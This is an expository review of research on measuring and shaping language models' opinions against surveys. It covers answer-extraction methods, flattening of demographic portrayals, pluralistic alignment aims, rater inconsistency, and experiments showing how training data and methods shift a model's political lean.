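Chatbot users see a model's written reply, not the probabilities it assigns to answer letters. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six post-trained models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten different orders, and checked whether the most probable letter matched the option the model chose in its written reply.

The most probable answer letter and the model's written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused much of the difference. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but researchers who look only at the letters A to D still record an opinion. This matters for OpinionQA, where Santurkar and colleagues measured refusals by the probability of the "Refused" option and found few.

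The wording of the instructions also distorted the choice of letters. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told it to begin with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly than the letters.

Written answers were also more consistent when the order changed, in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may mean little, because a model that refuses to answer in every order counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose letters and text already mostly agreed.

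In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. They tried eight ways of obtaining an answer and measured how consistent the answers stayed when they reversed the options or replaced the letters with full text. The usual letter-probability method scored 0.27 for large models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Having the model write freely and then classify its own reply scored 0.76. Much of the models' apparent instability therefore came from how researchers extracted the answers.

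A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Ahnert and colleagues compared the simulated answers with those of real groups and found that having the model state a percentage for every option worked best overall.

### Playing a respondent or predicting the result

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because they give models one of two tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as one person, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The team compared three base models with post-trained versions of the same models on the 59 economic questions.

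For emulation, each model wrote 100 replies per question without seeing the options, so it could not favor a particular answer letter. Another language model then matched each reply to an option, and its matches agreed with a human reader's on 74% of a sample. The table shows the researchers' distances converted to alignment scores, averaged over the American public and six groups.

| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
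|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.848 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.766 | 0.859 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.862 | 0.798 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.852 | 0.847 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.786 | 0.884 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.911 |
| Even guess | 0.806 | 0.806 |

The base models all beat the even guess at emulation, even without being told which group to answer for. So the near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo's team found result partly from the lettered format, and base models contain information about opinion that the format does not reveal. The advantage is modest, though. On a measure that gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring option, the base models beat the even guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

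Post-training made all three models worse at emulation, and two of them did worse than an even guess. The post-trained models' replies to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared pairs of words. Post-trained models therefore lack variety even when they write freely, and letter bias can't explain that.

*Speak vs. Know* found a similar split between what post-trained models predict and how they answer. On World Values Survey questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage in writing differed from its most probable letter 37% of the time, averaged over three models. Human answers had a normalised entropy of about 0.77. The models' letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51, while their written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87.

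The stated percentages had higher alignment scores, averaging 0.843 to 0.875 against 0.765 to 0.804. But the top answer they implied was barely closer to the public's top answer, and most of their advantage came from spreading the percentages more realistically. The two methods measure different things, so one researcher could read the letters and correctly conclude that a model is dogmatic, while another could ask the same model for percentages and correctly conclude that it understands disagreement well.

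### A harder baseline for steered models

Beating an even guess is a weak test of whether a model can be steered towards a group. Da Silva and colleagues used a harder baseline, which ignores demographics and gives every group the average answer of all the groups in the survey. This baseline matched or beat the model's accuracy in 157 of 164 tests, which covered eight models and their fine-tuned versions. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, and the researchers used both letter probabilities and full answers wherever they could.

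The models' median accuracy was 0.83, but their median score was 0.06 on a test of whether groups that were similar in the survey were also similar in the model's answers. On that test, 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Even models that varied their answers enough between groups rarely matched those differences to the right groups.

The survey questions and groups came from *Machine Bias* (Boelaert and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models don't consistently favour any one part of society. A model's answers vary too little from group to group, so the groups whose views happen to be close to its usual answer look well represented. Those groups change with the topic and the model.

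Grief-Albert and colleagues got a better result on a similar measure, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. They used only six groups, four defined by party or ideology, and asked about economic inequality, on which Americans divide predictably by politics. Da Silva's team used more than 600 combinations of country, age, sex, education, employment and marital status, and asked about happiness, ideology, religious attendance and trust. A model can predict how Democrats differ from Republicans on taxes and still fail to predict how a divorced German of 50 differs from a married one on happiness. The base models understated the differences between groups by about 30%, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

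### Which findings fall and which survive

The rankings of groups by base models lose most of their value as evidence of whose opinions the models hold, including the apparent good fit with poorer and moderate people and the poor fit with older and widowed people. The age gap also becomes weaker evidence against blaming young raters, because entropy could have produced the gap in davinci and confidence could have shrunk it in text-davinci-003, whatever the raters did.

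The shift towards wealthier and more educated people is in doubt because the gaps were small and a change in confidence could have produced at least some of them. The lean towards liberals is better supported, though its size is less certain. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's confident answers were often the ones most liberals choose, and the result held when they reordered the options.

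This objection is weakest against flattening, the finding that post-trained models give too narrow a range of answers. They do so in free text as well as in multiple-choice answers, and the finding doesn't depend on ranking one group above another. The poor results for steered models also withstand the objection, since these models fail to beat baselines that need no knowledge of the groups.

### A test that would settle it

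Researchers could settle the dispute about default answers with existing survey data, using questions on which two groups are equally united but favour opposite answers. Suppose wealthier people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over the four options, and poorer people divide 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An even split scores 0.83 for both groups, so evenness can't explain a gap between their scores. A model that divides 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% scores 0.95 for the wealthier group and 0.72 for the poorer one, and that gap can only come from the direction of its answers.

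The models should answer many times in their own words, without being told whom to represent, and researchers should count refusals separately. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model would show whether post-training causes a shift. If the post-trained version still matches wealthier people's views better on these mirror-image questions, its opinions have moved towards theirs. If it matches them better only on questions where wealthier people are more united, the test produced the difference.

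## The view that matching demographic groups is the wrong aim

Researchers who blame the skew on the sample or the training mostly agree that a better model's answers would match those of demographic groups more closely. There are two independent objections to that aim. One is that a demographic group is a poor stand-in for a viewpoint, because its members disagree. The other is that a model needn't mirror the public's opinions, however accurately surveys measure them.

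### How much a label leaves out

Suppose the small group in the earlier weighting example is a city's landlords, who make up 10% of residents, and the policy is rent control. Support is 20% among landlords, 70% among everyone else and 65% overall. Although the groups differ by 50 points, most of the disagreement in the city is within them. The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. For the whole city it is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.228. Within the groups it averages 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.205, which is about 90% of the total. With two equally large groups at 60% and 40% support, the figure is 96%.

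A demographic label in a prompt gives a model little information about how any one person in the group would answer. The model could still match the group's range of opinion by varying its answers in the right proportions. Critics object that in practice it tends to answer as one typical member of the group, often as an outsider imagines that person.

### Imitations of a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with free-text answers from 3,200 people. They chose 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as "Black woman". Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective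 of" each identity, and collected 100 replies per question.

They used six measures of similarity to check whether a model's replies were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the replies were significantly closer to the imitations.

| Identity | "What is it like to be …?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
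| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

The comparisons overlap because all six measures use the same replies, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. Portrayals of women and people aged 18 to 26 also resembled imitations in slightly more than half of the political comparisons. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively.

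Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so a model learns what "a blind person" thinks mainly from passages that mention blindness, many of them written by sighted people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The "White person" replies also resembled outsiders' imitations, possibly because White people seldom mention their own race.

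If this explanation is right, a cue that appears alongside people's own writing should work better than a label. Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The replies for Black men and women usually came closer to what those groups had written, but didn't fully match it. Names helped less for White men and women, and no name indicates that a person is blind or non-binary.

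### One typical member

The same study gives some of the clearest evidence of flattening. All four models gave less varied replies than people did on every question and nearly every measure. Participants sorted their own answers into five categories, and GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers. In a set of 100 replies, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three categories. The difference in who did the sorting could have affected that count, but two of the other measures compared the text directly and gave the same result. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people ignoring their pronouns. Participants described more varied experiences, and one reported using both "he" and "they".

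Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. But as the earlier 65/35 example showed, that objective rewards a model for reproducing the split in its data, not for always giving the more common answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same objective, expecting that more text from a population would teach a model that population's spread of opinion. None of the four models Wang and colleagues tested was a base model, so their study can't show which stage of training narrowed the replies, though post-training is the more likely cause.

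Newer models still have this problem, whatever its cause. The Koreans that GPT-6-sol simulated in 2026 were far more alike than real Koreans with the same traits.

Making word choice more random didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 1.4. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its replies were still less varied than people's on every measure except one that counted unusual words.

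Some researchers assign identities to a model simply to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues found that personality types, invented biographies and star signs produced at least as much variety as demographic labels. These alternatives also avoided suggesting that all Black women open a message with "Hey girl!", as GPT-4 did when given a demographic label. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* includes treating identity as a fixed essence in its list.

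A demographic label can also have too little effect. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, changed the whole demographic identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its predicted opinion distributions moved by less than 2% of their error, and not consistently towards the new group's real answers. Yet the model contained some information about how the groups differ. The distances between 169 groups' answers in Pew surveys correlated with the distances between the model's internal representations of those groups, at up to about 0.63 for some kinds of group but much more weakly for combinations of race and religion. Estimates read directly from one internal component were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers, but they were almost useless for telling which groups would favour an option on a particular question.

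A demographic label can make a model's free text stereotyped while leaving its survey answers nearly unchanged, because it can change what the model talks about without changing how its answers are distributed across the options.

### Several views for each group

If a label produces one typical member, an obvious remedy is to ask for several different members. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a method around this idea in *Demographic Pluralism*. For each question and country, a language model chooses relevant traits and combines them into groups. It always uses age and gender, and sometimes adds education, religion or ethnicity. It then writes several distinct perspectives for each group. The same model or another one predicts an opinion distribution from each perspective, and the results are averaged. The method uses population statistics but no survey answers.

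To isolate the effect of variation within groups, the researchers compared this with a version with only one written perspective per group. They checked both against individual survey records, which covered 79% of the groups. The numbers are Jensen–Shannon distances for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so lower is better.

| | One perspective per group | Several perspectives per group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
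| Distance from countries' answers | 0.314 | 0.211 | 32.9% |
| Distance from groups' answers | 0.381 | 0.267 | 29.9% |

The second row matters more here because errors for different groups can cancel out in a national figure. The groups' own figures improved almost as much as the national one.

Some of the gain could come from averaging, because combining several predictions spreads the answers out, and spread-out answers score well against divided groups whatever the perspectives contain. Wu and colleagues don't include a baseline that splits its guess evenly across the options, which would have tested this. They report that where more than 60% of a country chose one option, the method's predictions stayed concentrated and still beat the alternatives, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

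Their results also count against dropping demographic groups altogether. Generating varied perspectives without any demographic information usually made the predictions worse. On health and environment questions, letting the model choose which traits were relevant mattered more than having several perspectives per group.

However, this method can also exclude real minorities, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model discards combinations of traits that it classifies as implausible. The perspectives are also fictional, generated by a model that may have learned stereotypes about the group. A good match with a group's answers doesn't show that the invented people are believable.

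### Why group records are still useful

The evidence against labels is mostly evidence against asking a model to speak for a group, not against recording who supplied the data. A developer with such records can notice that a rater pool contains nobody over 65 and recruit some older raters, without knowing in advance which opinions are missing. OpenAI's old survey of its contractors is still useful because it shows gaps of this kind. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that widowed people and frequent churchgoers may also be hard to recruit through the usual labelling companies, which a developer with group records could easily check.

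A low alignment score can prompt the same kind of check. Without a breakdown of the results by age, researchers could not have discovered that the test itself might have produced the poor scores for older people.

Finer demographic groups are better proxies for viewpoints, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend combining traits in some cases. But finer groups also contain fewer respondents. If two unrelated traits are each found in 10% of people, a survey of 3,750 will include about 37 people with both, and the margin of error for that group is about 16 points. At some point it makes more sense to group people by their stated opinions than by their demographics.

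### Should a model mirror the public at all?

The other objection is that some widespread opinions are prejudiced or mistaken, and a model that matched them would repeat the prejudices and mistakes. The objection would hold even if every group were unanimous and every survey were perfect.

Santurkar and colleagues, whose OpinionQA test did most to popularise the comparison, make this point themselves. They describe the test as a probe, not "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", and give matching racist views as an example of an undesirable way to score higher. They also point out that one default answer can't match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

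Sorensen and colleagues add that matching requires a target population, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. Americans, the chatbot's users and the world's adults would give three different distributions of answers. For many open-ended questions, no survey has measured any of these distributions.

A model can match the city's distribution of opinion without any user seeing that distribution, because a person who asks a chatbot about rent control usually gets one reply. If the model matches the city's opinion perfectly, it tells 65% of users to support rent control and 35% to oppose it, and chance decides which answer each user gets.

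Supporters of matching have two good replies. First, researchers sometimes need it. A model that stands in for respondents in a trial run of a survey should give prejudiced answers as often as people do, because removing the prejudice would make the trial misleading. Second, a chatbot that doesn't match the public still has to give some default answer. Santurkar and colleagues note that any response to a subjective question, even a refusal, can affect what the user believes. Comparing a model with the public shows how far its default departs from common opinion, which gives the developer something to justify, though it doesn't show that the departure is wrong.

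### Four aims for one question

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can accommodate disagreement. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting a particular perspective on request. Developers often prefer a fourth option, declining to take sides.

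The table shows what 1,000 residents of the imaginary city would get if they asked a chatbot whether to introduce rent control.

| Aim | What the model does | What the users see |
|---|---|---|
| Match population shares | Gives one answer, with the same odds as a random resident | About 650 see "yes" and 350 see "no" |
| Present the range of reasonable views | Sets out the main positions and the reasons for each | Everyone sees both cases |
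| Answer as a named group on request | Imitates a landlord when a user asks for one | Of those who ask, about 80% see "no" and 20% "yes" |
| Decline to take sides | Explains the issue or refuses to discuss it, but gives no verdict | Nobody sees a verdict |

The aims overlap in the landlord row because landlords disagree with one another. A faithful answer on their behalf has to match the share of landlords who hold each view or present the range of views. A model that always answered "no" would hide their disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this and suggest presenting a range when the requested perspective belongs to a population rather than, say, a single ethical theory.

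For advice, presenting the range seems the best of the four, because each user sees the disagreement, but deciding which answers are reasonable is hard. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second condition includes popular mistakes and prejudices unless the developer adds a rule to exclude them, so this aim partly shares the problem with matching. The developer also still has to choose a population. Suppose the developer includes any view with at least 10% support. A proposal backed by half the landlords and nobody else has 5% support in the city, so the model would leave it out. Applying the threshold within each group would include the proposal, but that requires group records.

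Giving two positions equal space can also create false balance when one has much better evidence or far more support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has or how certain it is, although they say models are poor at this.

Developers can build such a model in several ways. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, collects comments from models trained on different communities and has another model merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports the view that ordinary post-training may already be compatible with this aim, since long replies tend to mention a few perspectives.

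A model meant to present a range of views can still favour the majority in what it includes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, even though the models had been given the opinions. The scores came from an automatic judge that the researchers had trained on people's ratings. It is a rough measure, since its correlation with human judgements was about 0.48, where 1 is perfect, but the next best model the researchers tried reached only about 0.20.

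### What OpenAI and the US government ask for

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". It commits the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. This commitment does not require the default answer to match public opinion.

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, required the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that "refusing to discuss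 a topic is itself a form of agenda", so silence does not count as neutrality. OpenAI therefore combines three of the four aims. By default the model takes no side and sets out the range of views, and a user can ask it for a particular perspective.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation but not political neutrality (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier approach to contested questions probably continues.

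OpenAI's test for political bias shows what the company means by neutrality. The test has about 500 questions based on American party platforms and culturally salient issues, with five political variations of each topic, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The news article of the same name says the test checks whether a model expresses personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from only one side.

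The article's complaint that OpenAI never defines bias is too harsh, since the company defines it in terms it can measure. A better complaint is that questions drawn from party platforms are likely to miss people whose views fit neither party. A model could be perfectly fair to Democrats and Republicans without ever mentioning what those people think.

American federal policy also requires neutrality, but only in the AI systems the government buys. Briefly reports that an executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Of the four aims, this is closest to declining to take sides. Neutrality and truth seeking can conflict, because on some disputed questions the evidence favours one party's claim, and a model that reports it will look partisan to the other. The government is a very large customer, so AI companies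 have a commercial reason to show that their models are neutral.

The usual survey tests are poorly suited to a model that follows such a policy. Even if the model would answer a question about rent control with a balanced explanation, a test that reads only the answer letters still records an opinion. The score may reveal a leaning that affects other replies, but it doesn't measure whether the model behaves as its developer intended.

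### When a rating isn't a preference

Matching people's opinions also assumes that they have opinions to match. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings used in post-training don't record settled preferences. Survey researchers have known about the problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to a political question had little relation to the answers they gave when asked again later. People often answer questions they have never considered because they want to be polite or avoid looking ignorant.

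Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets where people rate text on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers took pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the ratings as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

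In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. The researchers judged that 25 of these were non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like preferences made up on the spot. For example, one rater's two scores for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model were 33 points apart, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless.

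Rater inconsistency has a more worrying effect on harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Random noise alone would be much less likely to push the average in one direction.

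Part of that link could come from the scale. A rater who scores every dangerous prompt at 100 is automatically consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can give varying scores. The wording comparisons also used only seven pairs of prompts, which weren't always as alike as the researchers suggest. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those requests are equally dangerous, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the second for an engineering question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks. They don't claim that the filtered verdicts are more accurate, and they leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

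Recruiting different groups wouldn't fix the inconsistency, because the raters' demographic traits, politics and psychology explained almost none of it. Even consistent raters may be judging different things. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting. Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values when they had only read the instructions differently.

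This is a serious difficulty for matching. If people form a view only when someone asks, the share who hold it depends partly on the wording, and there is no fixed distribution for a model to match. The problem is smaller for subjects people have already thought about. It is also smaller for a model that presents a range of views, because that requires knowing which views people hold but not exactly how many people hold each one. Filtering is risky too, because people who are torn about a question may give different answers on different days, and a developer who keeps only consistent raters could end up training a model mostly on people who are sure of their views.

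## Does changing the mix of opinions in the data change the model?

Much of the evidence about where a model's opinions come from is correlational, including the link that Ceron and colleagues found between training text and models' stances. To test whether the data shapes those opinions, researchers have to change the data and train the model again. The model's answers should change with the data if the sample is the main cause, whereas if the training method matters more, different methods should produce different answers from the same data.

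Two experiments varied the mix of opinions using survey answers. In one, researchers mixed two groups' answers in known proportions. In the other, they trained models on answers from one narrow part of the population and tested them on everyone.

### Eleven mixtures and five ways to train

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from OpinionQA for three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, leaving 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

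They trained on half of these questions and held back the rest. They used a language model to help reword each training question in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 examples for the party comparison. They then varied the share of examples with one group's most common answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the 30% Democratic set, 750 examples had the Democrats' answer and 1,750 had the Republicans'.

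The researchers used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Before the researchers trained them, these models picked the first option on at least about 95% of the questions, so they had no measurable leaning. Training always began with example answers, which taught the models to reply with an option number. Some models received no further training, while others went on to preference training with DPO, reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order.

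In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question (eight in this experiment), and training makes answers that earn above-average rewards more likely. Each time a question came up, Liu and colleagues rewarded one group's answer, choosing the group at random in proportion to the mix. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a 50/50 mix, so any lean in the finished model came mostly from the last stage.

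They measured the lean with an agreement score:

agreement score = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers matched each group's equally often. Unlike the alignment score, this score uses only the model's most probable answer and each group's most common one.

The amplification score measures how much further the model leaned than its training data did. When group 1 supplies more than half of the examples, the score is the agreement score minus group 1's share. When group 1 supplies less than half, it is group 1's share minus the agreement score. When Llama was trained on example answers that were 60% Democratic, its agreement score was 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.12. A negative score means the model leaned less than its data did.

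### Following the mix and overshooting it

On covered questions, those with reworded versions in the training data, the models followed the mix closely. After training on example answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.00 when all the answers were Republican and 0.98 when all were Democratic. When the data mixed answers from both groups, the models usually leaned further toward the majority group than the data did. The table shows this amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%.

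| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | +15 | −5 |
| Example answers, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Example answers, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Example answers, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Example answers, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

The average can't exceed 25 points because an agreement score can't exceed 1. Of the 45 combinations of model, pair and sequence, 44 overshot on covered questions. The exception was Qwen on education with DPO last in the sequence.

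The lean also spread, more weakly, to uncovered questions, which the models had never seen in any wording. Agreement changed mainly as the mix went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. It changed less for education than for party or religion.

The overshoot remained when the researchers added five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions, when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, and when they started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models.

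Writing out reasoning before answering did reduce this effect. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write a short argument for each example answer, and the trained models wrote their own arguments before choosing. Agreement then matched the mix of opinions in the training data almost one for one, so a model trained on 80% Democratic answers still sided with Democrats about 80% of the time. Reasoning does not always make a model more even-handed. In the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the three models, it raised the average distance from equal agreement from 0.14 to 0.21.

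### What the amplification score can hide

Counting only the most probable answer can make a model seem to exaggerate the majority opinion in its training data when it actually reproduces the mix accurately. Suppose two models train on a 60% Democratic mix and then answer 100 questions.

| | Agreement score | Amplification score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the Democrats' answer 60% of the time on every question | 1.00 | 0.40 |
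| Always gives the Democrats' answer on 60 questions and the Republicans' on 40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model in the top row matches its data exactly, but its most probable answer is always the Democrats' answer. The other model never expresses the minority view, and its amplification score is zero.

Liu and colleagues also report the models' confidence, which helps to distinguish these cases. They measure it as 1 minus the normalised entropy. After balanced training on example answers alone, confidence was below 0.25, which on a two-option question means giving the most likely answer less than about 79% of the time. Confidence was 0.7 to 0.8 (roughly 95% for the most likely answer) when DPO came last, and above 0.9 (about 99%) when GRPO followed DPO.

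Some of the overshoot after training on example answers could therefore come from how the researchers counted. The overshoot after DPO is harder to explain that way, because those models gave one-sided answers and chose the larger group's answer more often than it appeared in the data. This fits the theory of how pooled preferences favour majorities. DPO followed by GRPO overshot least, but a user asking any one question would still almost always get the same side's answer.

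The researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full answer distributions. The overshoot shrank for every sequence, most of all for example answers alone, but it didn't disappear. This check is also flawed, because it compares the model with the two groups' real survey answers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are similar on many questions. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, and a model trained on a 60% Democratic mix says yes 60% of the time. Its answers match the mix, but because 60% exceeds the Democrats' own 55%, it gets the maximum agreement score of 1.

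### Opinions or option numbers

A more serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mix usually reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers agreed with Democrats less. The models had apparently learned which number to give for a question rather than which view to express. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect slightly for models trained only on example answers and much more for the others.

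The researchers ran these checks only on covered questions, so a habit of picking certain option numbers may explain part of the spread to uncovered ones. Evangelicals' most common answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered religion questions. If the uncovered questions follow the same pattern, a model that had only learned to pick higher numbers would match evangelicals' most common answer on about two thirds of them.

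The experiment is good evidence that the mix of opinions in the training data controls a model's answers when the test resembles that data, but much weaker evidence about what the model would say in conversation.

### Whether balanced data can undo a lean

A developer who finds that a model leans politically might try to correct it with a balanced dataset. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each version further on every mix of opinions.

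A second round of training on example answers brought every version of the model to equal agreement when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, however far that version had leaned before.

DPO was much less effective. With balanced data, each version stayed close to where it started. The version trained only on Republican answers became roughly neutral when 70% of the new preferences were Democratic. To correct a strong lean with DPO, a developer would have to skew the data the other way, and would need to know how strong the lean was to decide how far to skew it.

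GRPO couldn't correct that version at all. It still leaned Republican even when every reward went to the Democrats' answer, probably because the model never tried that answer. If the model picks the Republican option in all eight attempts, they earn about the same reward, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. The version trained only on Democratic answers still gave an occasional Republican one, and it did become neutral when most of the rewards went to Republican answers.

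Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO left even more versions that no mix could bring to equal agreement. With DPO followed by GRPO, this happened for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. That sequence also overshot least in the main experiment. A method that adds little lean of its own can still preserve one the model already has, so a developer can't judge the method by its amplification score alone.

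These results support both sides of the dispute. Changing the data changed the models substantially, but the same balanced data removed a lean under one method and barely changed it under another.

### A check with written answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of option numbers by having models answer 550 questions in free text. GPT-4o then classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

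Training on example answers changed the models' stances early and often substantially. The researchers compared two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which a language model wrote. About 72% of the WildChat examples they sampled were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view on immigration, but training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral replies on that topic by 38 points. Alpaca raised that share by 1 point and the share of supportive replies by 15.

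Training on two widely used preference datasets then had less effect. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies took a similar stance and differed mainly in style, so training on them did little to change the model's stance. On climate change, however, supportive replies rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another, so Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they call the effect minimal.

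The researchers also built preference pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised Llama's share of supportive replies by 53 points. Reversing every preference moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. With proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the share of supportive replies changed by 0 points in one direction and 2 in the other.

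That last result is the clearest case of the method mattering more than the data, since reversing every preference made almost no difference. The researchers think the penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the answers from changing much, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. Recruiting different raters could therefore have little effect if the earlier example answers have already set the model's stance.

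### How a lean passes to other models

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues tested whether a political or religious lean would pass from teacher to student even if the teacher answered no opinion questions. They paired Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: sentence puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on the answers.

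The students' opinions moved slightly toward their teachers'. On covered questions, the opposing teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on average, while their students' were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, or about two to six answers in every 100. The gap was in the expected direction for every type of question, pair of groups and student model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

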